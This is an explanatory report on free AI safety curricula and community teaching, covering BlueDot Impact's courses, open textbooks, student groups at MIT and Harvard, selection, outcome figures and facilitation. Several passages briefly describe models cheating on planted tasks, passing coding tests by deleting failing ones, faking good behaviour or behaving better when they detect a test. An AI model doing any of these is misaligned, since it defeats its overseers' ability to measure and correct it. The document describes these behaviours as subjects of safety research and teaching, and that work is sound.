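# Free AI safety curricula and community teaching as a way to train technical safety researchers

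## What open AI safety curricula are and who uses them

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially highly capable ones. Technical AI safety is research and engineering on the systems themselves, as opposed to law and policy. Much of this research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An open AI safety curriculum is a planned sequence of readings, lectures or exercises that anyone can use for free. People study these curricula alone, lecturers build university courses on them, and members of student and city groups teach them to one another. The organisations that publish them generally hope that some readers will become professional safety researchers.

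### What technical AI safety researchers do

A researcher picks a question about how a model behaves and designs an experiment that could answer it. An engineer writes and runs the code. In small teams one person often does both.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a researcher might record those numbers while the model plays a cheerful assistant and then a sullen one. If a pattern appears only in the sullen case, the researcher can suppress it and see whether the sullenness goes away. BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free courses in the subject, and its blog index, *Sitemap* (2026), includes a similar project on the "personas" of language models.

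An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a hundred office tasks, plant a chance to cheat in half of them, and count how often the model cheats. That count is a poor guide to how the model behaves outside tests if it behaves better whenever it detects one, so some researchers study whether models can detect tests.

Training work changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outcomes of a model's actions, and the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Suppose a coding model has learned to pass its tests by deleting the ones that fail. A researcher could change the reward so that deleting tests earns nothing, train the model again, and then evaluate whether the behaviour has stopped or taken another form.

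### How many people work in the field

Estimates of the field's size differ by a factor of two or more, partly because they count different groups. The newest is from an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, in which its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said that "something like two to three thousand people" work full-time on making AI go well. In an earlier post, BlueDot Impact estimated about 2,000, without explaining how it got that number, and called for 100,000 by 2030. Both estimates are round figures from an organisation that recruits for the field.

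The best documented count, from September 2025, is older and lower. It went organisation by organisation and found about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time posts make one), with about 620 at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations concerned with policy, governance or advocacy. Its compiler looked for organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. The tally leaves out people who do safety research at employers that don't use the label, including many university researchers, and it misses a number of Chinese institutes. It is probably also too low for the large companies. It counted 15 technical and 10 governance staff at OpenAI, whereas a separate count of safety staff at four AI companies found roughly 200 at OpenAI alone, though the two may have defined "safety" differently. The tally overcounts staff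 at a few policy institutes with broad remits.

The best current estimate for the whole field, including policy, is therefore a rough one of two to three thousand people. The count of 620 technical staff is better treated as a minimum.

### From reading lists to courses

Reading lists came before courses. Leike (2016) wrote an early one, *AI safety syllabus*, for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It was meant for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science and for people moving from other disciplines. Most of the list is standard university textbooks, with chapter numbers: Bishop or Murphy for machine learning, the first twelve chapters of Wasserman for statistics, Sutton and Barto for reinforcement learning, and others on deep learning, game theory and formal logic. Later, in his advice on doctorates, Leike pointed to four papers that set out the open problems in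 safety.

Following the syllabus would have taken years. Leike called a PhD "usually a prerequisite" for a job as a researcher, and he advised doctoral students to master a field such as machine learning first and turn to safety in their last year or two. For subjects a university did not offer, he suggested reading the books in one's free time or finding an online course. 80,000 Hours has since marked the page as superseded. In an April 2024 note, its editors write that the field has progressed substantially since 2016 and direct readers to newer material, starting with the curricula of a course.

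*How educational courses help build fields*, by a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, describes how courses came to replace reading lists. The co-founder recalls that in 2020, newcomers to alignment were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The posts were in no particular order, and beginners could not easily tell the important ones from half-formed ideas. Repeating the same basic explanations in conversations took up researchers' time, and people who were afraid of looking foolish never asked to talk to them.

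The co-founder had the same problem in a Cambridge reading group on technical papers. New people turned up, could not follow and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same concepts. Few universities taught AI safety, but the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, had promoted it as a cause for some years, so many interested people had no course to take. Volunteers in the local effective altruism group organised what became the 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks). One early cohort had around 150 participants, according to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*.

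Some researchers saw no need for a course, since they had taught themselves from the original papers and thought any serious person could do the same. The co-founder grants that people willing to do this would probably make good researchers, but replies that even they lose time building their own syllabus and may never find the best material. Other critics feared that a course would advertise the idea of AGI and inspire people to build it. The co-founder answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after the release of ChatGPT a course could add little publicity. The ChatGPT argument doesn't apply to the first cohorts, which met before its release.

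It is also unclear how few resources newcomers had. Besides 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had public reading guides by 2017, so part of the problem may have been that few newcomers knew of them. Awareness is still a problem with the newer curriculum. One commenter on the co-founder's post, who gives career advice, found that most people they spoke to did not know they could study it on their own.

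### Curriculum and course

A curriculum is a set of teaching materials, and a course adds dates, people and usually some form of selection. People who take a course together on the same dates form a cohort. In a reading course, a facilitator leads each group's discussion of set material without lecturing, while in a programming course, teaching assistants help learners as they work through exercises.

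BlueDot Impact offers both a technical AI safety course and a curriculum that anyone can use without applying. Its *Technical AI Safety* explains that people who want to join the course apply, state when they are free, and wait to be matched with a discussion group. BlueDot Impact's *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)* allows a college society to advertise a course "based on" the curriculum, but not to announce a round of "the BlueDot AGI Strategy course", because the society supplies the group, the facilitator and the timetable.

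Participants likewise earn certificates through courses. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, supports courses on its free online textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. It commonly expects participants to read the book, attend at least 80 per cent of the sessions and hand in a final project.

Completion rates and lists of alumni in good jobs reflect the whole course, including the applicants its organisers chose and the facilitators they found, as well as the readings. People who study the same readings alone go through no selection and have no facilitator, so their results may be quite different.

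### Three degrees of openness

UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Educational Resources (OER)* (2019) defines teaching material as an open educational resource if it is in the public domain, or if its owner has released it under a licence that permits "no-cost access, re-use, re-purpose, adaptation and redistribution by others". Material that is free to read but that others may not change does not meet this definition.

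Some of the best-known AI safety material is free to read but has limits on reuse. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is free to read in full on the web, and its open-access edition has a "non-commercial, no derivatives" Creative Commons licence. A lecturer may assign the book and share unaltered copies, with credit, for non-commercial purposes, but would need permission to publish a shortened version or a translation.

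Other material is free to adapt, so a teacher can cut chapters, update examples, translate the text and give the result to students. CeSIA describes the Atlas as open source and invites others to build courses on it. The exact permissions still depend on the licence, because the phrase "open source" does not by itself establish details such as whether commercial use is allowed.

Reading courses often have a curriculum that is free to adapt but readings that belong to other people. BlueDot Impact lets anyone share and alter its resource lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, provided that they credit it and run the course under their own name. These terms appear to satisfy UNESCO's definition for everything BlueDot Impact wrote. But much of the weekly reading consists of linked articles and papers by others, and BlueDot Impact warns that anyone who wants to copy or translate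 those may have to ask the owners. A group in Brazil could translate the discussion questions into Portuguese immediately, but could spend weeks asking authors for permission to translate the readings.

Relying on links to outside readings also causes a teaching problem. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors, the Atlas team complained that AI safety courses relied on a patchwork of blog posts and papers that varied in technical depth and style, which made coherent learning difficult. The team was raising money for a textbook, so it had an incentive to emphasize this problem, but the criticism is fair because a beginner who reads five authors in a week may meet the same idea under several names.

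### Who uses the material

Self-study requires the least from other people. Learners choose the order and pace, pay nothing, and need nobody's approval to start, but they have no one to notice when they misunderstand something. Leike's remedy in 2016 was to do plenty of exercises, which show learners whether they understand a topic or only think they do.

In a university course, the lecturer is responsible for that check. The lecturer can assign a whole open textbook or single weeks from a reading course, then add problem sets, grades and credit towards a degree. Unlike people studying in the evenings, students do not have to justify the time to themselves, but they must already be at a university where someone is willing to teach the subject.

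Community groups fall between the two. A student society or city group finds a room, recruits participants and goes through the material together, often with a facilitator who is only slightly ahead of the others (near-peer teaching). Groups can share the preparation. For example, AI Safety Collab offered local groups an eight-week course with an optional four-week project (*AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign ups open*, 2025). The technical track used the Atlas, and the governance track used BlueDot Impact's curriculum.

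Both students and working professionals use these curricula. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who had already done some reading reports that the course introduced whole areas of the field, including threat models and approaches to evaluation. The unit on mechanistic interpretability changed what the engineer was working on.

### The route from first course to job

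Leike entered research through a doctorate, as many people still do. A shorter route has developed around the open curricula. It usually begins with a part-time introductory course based on reading and discussion. Afterward, participants should be able to follow the main arguments and say which kind of work appeals to them, but the course alone does not prepare them to run experiments.

Skills training comes next. Learners write code to build and train small models, examine their internals and design evaluations. Some do this in a bootcamp such as ARENA, which is a short, full-time and usually residential course, and others work through similar exercises at weekends or alone. After that comes a research fellowship, a paid and selective programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. MATS is the best-known example. Fellows who do well leave with finished research and a mentor who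 can vouch for it, and then apply to AI companies, research non-profits, university groups or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

The steps between course and job exist because employers have little time to train people. When BlueDot Impact asked more than ten AI safety organisations about hiring, it found that they most needed people who could "hit the ground running". People with strong research experience can skip steps, and some go straight from a doctorate or an engineering job to a safety team.

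Far fewer people finish this route than start it. BlueDot Impact counts more than 10,000 people trained since 2022 and "100s" now working on making AI go well, figures that include its governance and biosecurity courses as well as the technical one. MATS, a later step on the route, reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. But MATS chooses its fellows from people who were already trying hard to enter the field, and some of them would have succeeded without it. A count of alumni in jobs therefore doesn't measure a programme's counterfactual effect, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the programme. BlueDot Impact's co-founder makes the same point about introductory courses, whose participants sign up because the subject already interests them. This uncertainty weakens the case for expanding the courses, which rests on the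 claim that talent is the bottleneck in AI safety.

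## BlueDot Impact: a reading course that anyone may run

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum for the Cambridge effective altruism group in 2021, and Dewi Erwan ran the programme around it. Participants read for eight weeks, starting with an optional introduction to machine learning, and then spent several weeks on a project of their choice. For each week of reading, Ngo set core and optional texts, discussion prompts and two exercises to choose between. Groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning met online with a facilitator for 90 minutes each week.

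Ngo had little time to write new material, so he mostly used existing articles, papers and videos. RAISE, an earlier project, had tried to write its own AI safety course and failed. Its founder later concluded that the Cambridge team was succeeding because it could skip the writing and concentrate on running the course.

The syllabus was public, and readers helped correct it. One former participant pointed out that the second week's core readings assumed an AGI would pursue large-scale goals. The participant had learned on the course that this was open to dispute. Ngo agreed and swapped in a report by Joe Carlsmith that gives reasons to expect such systems.

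The people who ran the early rounds then founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses, according to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment* shows that they were running AGI Safety Fundamentals as BlueDot Impact by the round that began in February 2023. A later version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, lasted twelve weeks.

The current Technical AI Safety course is shorter. BlueDot Impact offers its six units for free over six days or six weeks. Each unit takes about five hours, with two to three hours of reading and writing followed by a two-hour video call with a facilitator and around eight peers.

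### How the syllabus has changed since 2021

The table lists the weeks of Ngo's course next to the closest parts of the current course. The unit titles and the reading times below come from BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI*.

| 2021 curriculum | Closest part of BlueDot's present courses |
|---|---|
| Week 0: machine learning (optional) | AI Foundations, a separate two-hour course |
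| Week 1: artificial general intelligence | Mostly AGI Strategy, a separate course |
| Weeks 2 and 3: misaligned goals, threat models | AGI Strategy, and unit 1: The technical challenge with AI |
| Week 4: learning from humans | Unit 2: Training safer models |
| Week 5: decomposing tasks | No unit of its own |
| Week 6: interpretability, mathematical theory of agents | Unit 4: Understanding AI |
| Week 7: governance | Frontier AI Governance, a separate course |
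| Week 8: project | Project Sprint, a separate programme |
| No equivalent | Unit 3: Detecting danger |
| No equivalent | Unit 5: Minimising harm |
| No equivalent | Unit 6: Start contributing |

Roughly the first half of the 2021 course explained why advanced AI might be dangerous. Participants read forecasts of when AGI might arrive and Nick Bostrom's argument that an AGI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. BlueDot now teaches much of this in AGI Strategy, which it strongly recommends to technical applicants but doesn't require. People who take only the technical course may therefore miss much of the argument that AI might be dangerous. This was already a weakness in 2024, when facilitators found the course unclear about its focus on catastrophic risks and Jones (2024) agreed with them in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*.

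Unit 2 comes closest to continuing the old syllabus. In 2021 participants studied several ways for an AI system to learn from people, such as copying their behaviour or learning from their feedback. Learning from feedback has since become a standard step in training chatbots. The current unit starts earlier in the training process, with 50 minutes on choosing the data. One participant's summary of the BlueDot Impact course also mentions the limits of what training can achieve and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles.

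The course had no week on evaluations in 2021, when Ngo's examples of misbehaving systems came from toy problems. In unit 3, participants now spend an hour and 40 minutes on evaluations in general, then another hour on how one company of their choice (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) tests its models.

Interpretability used to share a week with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical work on agents, but now has its own unit. According to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes, the mathematical work was still available as an alternative final week in early 2023, but no current unit title mentions it. In 2024, Jones found that participants rated the interpretability readings above those for any other session, but also complained about them most because they were so difficult.

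Unit 5 deals with defences, and its first section is called "Assuming harm". One of the main topics BlueDot lists for the course is AI control, which means methods that stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. In 2024, control was part of a new session on robustness and "unlearning". Participants thought it the less relevant topic that week, and Jones considered dropping it, partly because there were few good readings.

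In the last unit, participants spend nearly two hours choosing a focus and an hour writing a one-page plan, and then look through jobs and fellowships. Ngo's course ended with a project instead.

Some of these changes reflect changes in the field. By 2026 there were capable models to test, companies that published their testing methods, and fellowships that graduates could apply to. But BlueDot also chooses its topics with jobs in mind, so a line of research with few employers may lose space in the course regardless of its merits. For example, scalable oversight, which covers ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to check directly, had one week in 2021 and two in early 2023. BlueDot still lists it as a topic, but none of the six units is devoted to it.

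### A discussion session, step by step

Chris Strahle, who facilitates for BlueDot Impact, described his method in an August 2026 post, *How I facilitate*. His groups study biosecurity, but he wrote the post as a guide for new facilitators, and little of it is specific to biosecurity.

Two days before a session, Strahle reminds the group to do the reading and asks which optional exercise each person is preparing, so they don't all pick the same one. For example, a group of eight on unit 3 could assign two people to each of the four companies. Anyone who can't prepare should reschedule. Strahle skims the session plan before he starts the readings to see what the exercises require. He copies good quotations and open questions into the group's shared document and writes his own answers to the exercises.

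Strahle joins the call five minutes early to chat and catch technical problems. Participants spend the first few minutes silently reading and commenting on one another's notes. Strahle then asks whether anyone has come unprepared, and kindly asks those who have to reschedule and message him about what got in the way. He used to let unprepared people listen silently, but found that they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared again.

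In the first session, Strahle also shows everyone how to use the course site and the shared documents, because some of his past participants still couldn't find the site in the third week. He asks the group to keep cameras and microphones on, so that people can respond immediately, and to raise a virtual hand to speak. He presents these rules as defaults that the group can change.

**Exercises.** The shared document has a timer for each activity, which Strahle adjusts if a discussion is going well. For work in pairs or small groups, he opens breakout rooms, tells participants to ignore him, and moves between the rooms with his microphone off. Jones names two formats that BlueDot uses repeatedly. In think-pair-share, participants think alone, compare ideas with a partner and then report to the group. In teach-swap-explain, they teach one another material. A couple of participants found the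 repetition dull, but Jones kept the formats because he thought they taught the concepts very well.

Strahle finds it easier to challenge an answer constructively when he has already worked one out himself. When someone has been speaking for a minute or two, he raises his hand to signal that they have two more sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If that fails, he summarises their point and calls on the next person. He sometimes gives priority to someone who hasn't spoken yet.

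He has no rule for settling a dispute about facts, so whether a group reaches the right answer depends a good deal on what its facilitator knows. BlueDot promises an "AI safety expert" in every discussion, which a student society may be unable to provide. Even in BlueDot's own 2024 round, some participants and a facilitator complained that governance discussions had become centred on the United States or had assumed that Russia was a bad actor.

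If the next session also has optional exercises, the group divides them up before leaving. Strahle then pastes a link for anonymous feedback.

Participants in the 2024 round said the discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. But these comments come from end-of-course feedback, and only 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session. People who had stopped coming were probably less likely to fill in the form, and may have thought less of the discussions.

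### What a group may copy

A local group can run its own version of BlueDot's courses without asking permission. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (Landes, February 2026) sets out the terms. Groups may use the course materials, BlueDot's facilitator templates and the materials from its facilitator training course. BlueDot shares almost all of its software code on GitHub, and learners in an independent group can track their reading on BlueDot's site. BlueDot won't train a group's facilitators or host the software for the group, and it can't give permission to copy linked readings that belong to other people.

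A group must give credit, use its own name, and accept the material without any guarantee that it is correct. Under Landes's rules, a group may not advertise its version simply as "the AGI Strategy Course", or claim to run it in collaboration with BlueDot unless BlueDot has agreed. It may issue certificates for its own course "based on the BlueDot Impact curriculum", but not for completing a BlueDot course. These rules reserve BlueDot certificates for people who have passed BlueDot's admissions process.

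The organiser of an official BlueDot cohort has to contact BlueDot first and must either have facilitated for it before or know the field well. BlueDot pays the organiser its normal facilitator rate. Every participant applies through the standard process, and if too few local applicants pass, the cohort doesn't go ahead. Those who get in receive a certificate, access to BlueDot's online community and career help. Members of an independent group get none of these from BlueDot, though they can apply to a live course later.

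Landes also asks independent groups to report how many people finished and whether any stood out, so BlueDot can connect promising people with opportunities. The free material thus helps BlueDot find talent where it has no staff.

### Why BlueDot turns people away

In 2022, the Cambridge team offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, about three in four. Admission has since become harder. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact reported that it rejected more than half of applications to AGI Strategy and about 75 per cent of those to Frontier AI Governance. For the technical course, Jones's published figures give a rough guide. LinkedIn advertisements in 2024 cost about £76 per application and £228 per accepted application, so the course accepted about one in three of those applicants.

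Many of the people BlueDot Impact rejects want a different course. Some need to help a company comply with the EU AI Act, and others want to study bias in hiring software, which BlueDot's courses on advanced AI don't cover. BlueDot suggests other providers to both groups.

Among applicants who want to work on advanced AI, BlueDot favours those who have already started, for example by writing, building something or applying for jobs. It has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest titles who showed more initiative. Applicants also need a plan they will act on within six months. A plan to "apply for fellowships" is too vague, and BlueDot sees it in dozens of applications every round.

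The discussion format is another reason to select participants. A group has room for about eight people and needs a facilitator, and one passive member makes it worse for the others. BlueDot treats the effort applicants put into their applications as a sign of how they will behave in the group. Facilitators were also scarce in the early years. In 2022 the organisers sent last-minute messages asking people they knew to help.

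BlueDot's own data suggest that its selection is only slightly better than chance at identifying the strongest people. In BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, 20 per cent of the participants who turned out to be strong had been rated "neutral" when they applied, compared with 25 per cent of all participants. If the ratings were uninformative, the two shares would be about the same. BlueDot also reviewed some rejected applications and concluded that it had probably missed good people. It has since changed its application form.

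Besides a place in a discussion, people admitted to AGI Strategy get access to a community of more than 8,000 people, individual advice and grants, according to BlueDot Impact's description in April 2026. On the technical course, BlueDot Impact looks for high-potential participants and introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leaders. Unlike the readings, this help is scarce, and it may be the main reason to apply for someone who already studies well alone.

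### Projects, grants and a residential week

In 2024, Jones judged that participants had learned the main techniques very well, but that the course was only "okay" at building motivation and skills such as critical thinking and telling good research ideas from bad ones. Some participants also wanted more coding. BlueDot has since put most of the practical work into separate programmes.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is a free programme in which participants spend 25 hours on a project, such as extending a paper or repeating an evaluation, and publish the result. They meet with about eight peers and an expert for an hour each week to report progress and get feedback. The expert helps them choose and narrow a project but doesn't teach programming, so they should already be comfortable with code. Graduates of the technical course have priority. In 2024, when projects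 were still part of the main course, some participants thought 20 hours was too little for substantial work.

The best projects are small but real pieces of research. In the January 2026 round, Ivan Wiryadi studied probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal numbers as input. Other researchers had trained these probes to detect high-stakes conversations. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian, which the probes had not been trained on, and tested the probes without retraining them. On one model their average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes had lost much more, between 6 and 13 per cent, when they moved from artificial training data to more natural conversations, so Wiryadi concluded that the shift to natural conversations was the more urgent problem. In another project, Tristan von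 Busch decoded the intermediate steps of a model that reasons without writing its reasoning down, and found cases where a wrong answer changed to the right one along the way. BlueDot Impact named both projects among the best of the round, so they give little idea of what a typical participant produces.

Participants who need computing power can apply for a Rapid Grant. By April 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 77 of these grants, worth just over $50,000 in total. Most paid for computing, usually a few hundred dollars at a time, but the larger ones paid for other things. AI Safety Poland received $4,800 for meetups around the country, the organiser of a weekly reading group on evaluations received $3,000, and a facilitator in Buenos Aires received $4,200 to run the Project Sprint there. One person received $8,000 to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. These four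 grants and two others that BlueDot highlighted add up to $26,000, about half of the total.

BlueDot called these larger grants some of its "highest-impact bets", but gave little evidence for this. For the Polish group, it cited hundreds of attendees and dozens of people who later took a BlueDot course. This shows that the grant helped recruitment, but not whether it helped research. BlueDot still raised the maximum grant to $10,000. It now lists Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, and career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who leave a job to enter the field.

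BlueDot Impact experimented with in-person teaching at *Context Week*, which brought 24 participants to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources, argued for positions the organisers assigned, and compared strategies for responding to advanced AI. Each drafted a memo on their career options and discussed it with facilitators, practitioners and peers. BlueDot has ended the experiment, though people can still register interest. It is too early to know whether the week changed anyone's career.

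### What the outcome figures measure

BlueDot Impact's fullest account of what happened to its students is *2022 AI alignment course impact*. It reports that 123 of the 342 people offered a place in the 2022 round were working roughly full-time on AI safety by early 2024. BlueDot gives this as 37 per cent, though it is closer to 36. Only 18 of the 342, or 5 per cent, were working on AI safety when they applied.

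BlueDot got the starting figure by reading people's applications. For the later one, it searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. The 342 people include everyone offered a place, because in 2022 the organisers mostly didn't know who attended. Some may never have come to a session, so the share among actual participants could be higher.

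Of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety work, 85 already wanted to do so when they applied to the course. BlueDot Impact believes the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. In the body of its report, BlueDot judges that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but in the conclusion it counts all 20 as people who would not be.

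Even 20 would be a good result for the money. The round cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of those 20 people. But BlueDot got the number by interpreting old career plans and what alumni said about themselves. ChatGPT also came out between the course and the survey, and interest in AI safety grew quickly, so some people with no plans in early 2022 might have entered the field anyway. BlueDot published no response rate for the survey and no comparison group, though it could have looked up the 108 applicants who received no offer as it did the 342 who received one.

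The 2024 figures measure what people did during the course. Jones explained that BlueDot relied on such measures because careers take a long time to change and the course's contribution to them is hard to isolate. He reported that 50 per cent of participants in the June round submitted a project, up from 36 per cent in March 2024 and 17 per cent in February 2023. New templates and keeping people in the same group throughout may have helped more people submit projects, though Jones was unsure of the cause. Judges rated 56 per cent of the June projects as high-quality, so 28 per cent of all participants produced one. The share rated high-quality was up from 42 per cent in March, but BlueDot hired outside judges for the first time in June, and they may have been more generous.

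BlueDot's more recent claims are less informative. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and quoted BlueDot's claim that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". She found no definition of an impactful role, no sample size and no account of the method. BlueDot's count of hundreds of alumni in the field has the same problem.

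None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, since the two groups should be similar. BlueDot is a good candidate for such a study because it has trouble telling strong applicants from neutral ones and has many applicants.

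## Student and city groups that run their own courses

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teaches an eight-week introduction to AI safety every autumn, spring and summer. The course began as an adaptation of Ngo's 2021 curriculum. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, the current round started in the week of 28 September 2026. Anyone may apply, though MIT students have priority. Applicants need no background in machine learning.

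### Eight weeks at MIT

Participants who are new to neural networks can first study them at their own pace. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals Summer 2026 Curriculum* then lists eight topics:

1. Trends and timelines: what drives AI progress, and when AGI might arrive.
2. Outer alignment: how developers can reward the wrong behaviour because the goal they write down only approximates the one they have in mind.
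3. Inner alignment: how a model can learn a different goal from the intended one, or fake good behaviour.
4. Threat models: how AI could cause serious harm, for example by seeking power, helping bioterrorists or gradually leaving people with less say over their own affairs.
5. Control and scalable oversight.
6. Interpretability and evaluations.
7. Governance and liability, including tort law and US export controls on China.
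8. Research and careers.

Half of these topics concern why advanced AI might be dangerous, which BlueDot mostly teaches in a separate course. MAIA's participants get the whole argument for AI risk but have less time for technical research. Interpretability and evaluations share one two-hour meeting, whereas BlueDot gives each its own unit. The MIT course takes 16 hours and BlueDot's technical course about 30.

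MAIA revises the syllabus between rounds. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals Spring 2026 Curriculum* has almost the same topic descriptions as the summer one, except in the sixth week. For that week, MAIA replaced alignment auditing with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

In term time, about ten participants and two facilitators meet each week in MAIA's office, and the club provides dinner. Summer groups meet on Zoom, with about six participants and one facilitator. Year-round, participants read during the meeting and have no homework. The facilitators are club members with experience of AI safety research.

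People who finish the course can apply for membership, which gives them a desk they can use at any hour, computing power, weekly research discussions and more advanced training. The course therefore also supplies the club with future facilitators. MAIA reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. But people with research experience can join without taking the course, so the papers are weak evidence of what it teaches.

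AISST, MAIA's sister group at Harvard, is more selective about background and asks applicants to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to know the basics of machine learning. It has received more than 100 applications each semester and accepted about half.

### How far the syllabuses overlap

The Brown AI Safety Team's syllabus for autumn 2024 and the syllabus for spring 2026 from AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, share whole sentences. Both describe an eight-week course as a "first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research" and recommend the same six introductions to machine learning. Five of these have dates, all 2021 or earlier.

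The Brown and Irvine courses differ mostly in practical details. Brown participants who need the machine-learning introductions study them alone before the course starts, while Irvine covers them in the first session, along with current trends in AI and the case for safety work. Brown meetings have about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. Irvine mixes the two over an hour and a half to two hours. Irvine will also consider people for membership if they have read about half the material alone or completed a BlueDot course.

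CAIAC, the group at Columbia, also copies material. It introduces its reading group with the same four example topics that AISST used at Harvard in 2024, in nearly the same words.

Old introductions to neural networks do little harm, because the basics have changed slowly. A shared reading list is riskier when the subject is which dangers matter most, since newcomers at many universities could pick up the same opinions from the same few writers. The organisers at Harvard and MIT defended their reliance on Ngo's list in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, an account of their autumn 2022 course, because they thought any curriculum they wrote from scratch would probably have been significantly worse. If groups that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organisers replaced it before the later groups met. They also sometimes gave different groups different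 readings to compare the texts.

These trials could show which texts were clear and engaging, but not whether the list was balanced. In a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, an organiser at the University of Southern California (USC) wrote that many members there still doubted that AGI threatened human survival this century. So a reading list doesn't settle everyone's opinion, but the organiser responded by planning more material on the arguments for the threat.

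MAIA, at MIT, describes itself as a club for people "worried about human extinction due to AI", and none of its 2026 topic descriptions mentions arguments against that worry. Facilitators can raise such arguments, but whether they do depends on the people in each group. Assigning a good sceptical paper in the week on threat models would be an easy improvement.

### Reading at home or in the meeting

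In spring 2022, the Harvard group asked participants to read at home. That autumn, the group and MAIA moved all the core reading into the meetings. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes the format. Participants read each text in silence and discuss it before starting the next. Meetings last two hours instead of 90 minutes. Most texts take no more than 20 minutes to read, and the group may stop halfway through a long or difficult one to talk.

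Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones. The organisers recommended printing the texts and giving faster readers optional extras while they waited. Facilitators decide beforehand how long to spend on each discussion and interrupt it if the group is running out of time. When a discussion is going very well, they may skip a reading instead.

Two organisers who had seen both formats thought participants understood more when they read in the meeting. People who read at home may have rushed, and they couldn't ask a facilitator when something early in a text confused them. Discussions also improved, perhaps because everyone had just done the reading.

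This format covers the material in less depth. An hour of reading a week comes to eight hours over the course, whereas participants in two German rounds that used home reading told AIS Collab Germany that they prepared for about 135 to 145 minutes a week, or 18 to 19 hours over eight weeks. Few people answered those surveys, and they were probably the more diligent ones, but the gap is large. The Harvard and MIT version also left out governance and projects.

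It is less clear that reading in the meeting improves attendance. It removes one reason to stay away, embarrassment at not having prepared. Yet *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* reports that about 40 per cent of participants dropped out. At Harvard and MIT combined, about 130 people enrolled in autumn 2022 and about 60 were still attending near the end. In Germany, attendance fell from about 90 to 40 per cent in one round and from 78 to 48 per cent in the next. These losses are similar, although the Harvard and MIT groups met in person and the German groups mostly met online.

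The organisers had other explanations for participants leaving, which was a worse problem at MIT. The MIT groups started later in the term, had no office and included fewer groups of friends. Interpretability, many participants' favourite subject, didn't come up until weeks seven and eight, when many people had already left.

Harvard participants rated their course 8.6 out of 10. When asked how much they were considering a career in AI safety, their average score rose from 4.7 before the course to 7.4 after it. But only about 45 per cent answered the first survey and 65 per cent the second, and the organisers acknowledged that selection probably explained part of the rise.

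Reading during meetings therefore makes most sense for technical papers and for students with a full timetable. A group whose members reliably prepare would cover much less material if it switched.

### Staffing a course for 48 people

Suppose a city group wants to teach 48 people in six classes of eight. Each class meets for two hours a week over eight weeks, or 16 hours, so the group needs 96 hours of facilitation.

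| Learners | Groups of eight | Hours of facilitation |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 96 |
| 96 | 12 | 192 |
| 480 | 60 | 960 |

Facilitators also need time to prepare. If each spends about two and a quarter hours a week on the readings, as the German participants did, the course for 48 people needs another 108 hours. One person can save some of this time by leading two groups on the same material. MAIA's arrangement of two facilitators for every ten learners takes more people, since 48 learners would need ten facilitators.

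A lecturer can teach 480 people in the same 16 hours as 48, but a discussion course with ten times as many learners needs ten times as many facilitators, unless its groups grow so large that some members stop talking.

Most new facilitators have to come from the people who finish the course. If half of the 48 finish, the group has 24 possible recruits. To double the course next term, it needs 12 facilitators. If all six current facilitators stay, a quarter of the finishers must agree to teach. If all six graduate and leave, half of the finishers must agree, and they will be leading discussions a few weeks after first reading the material.

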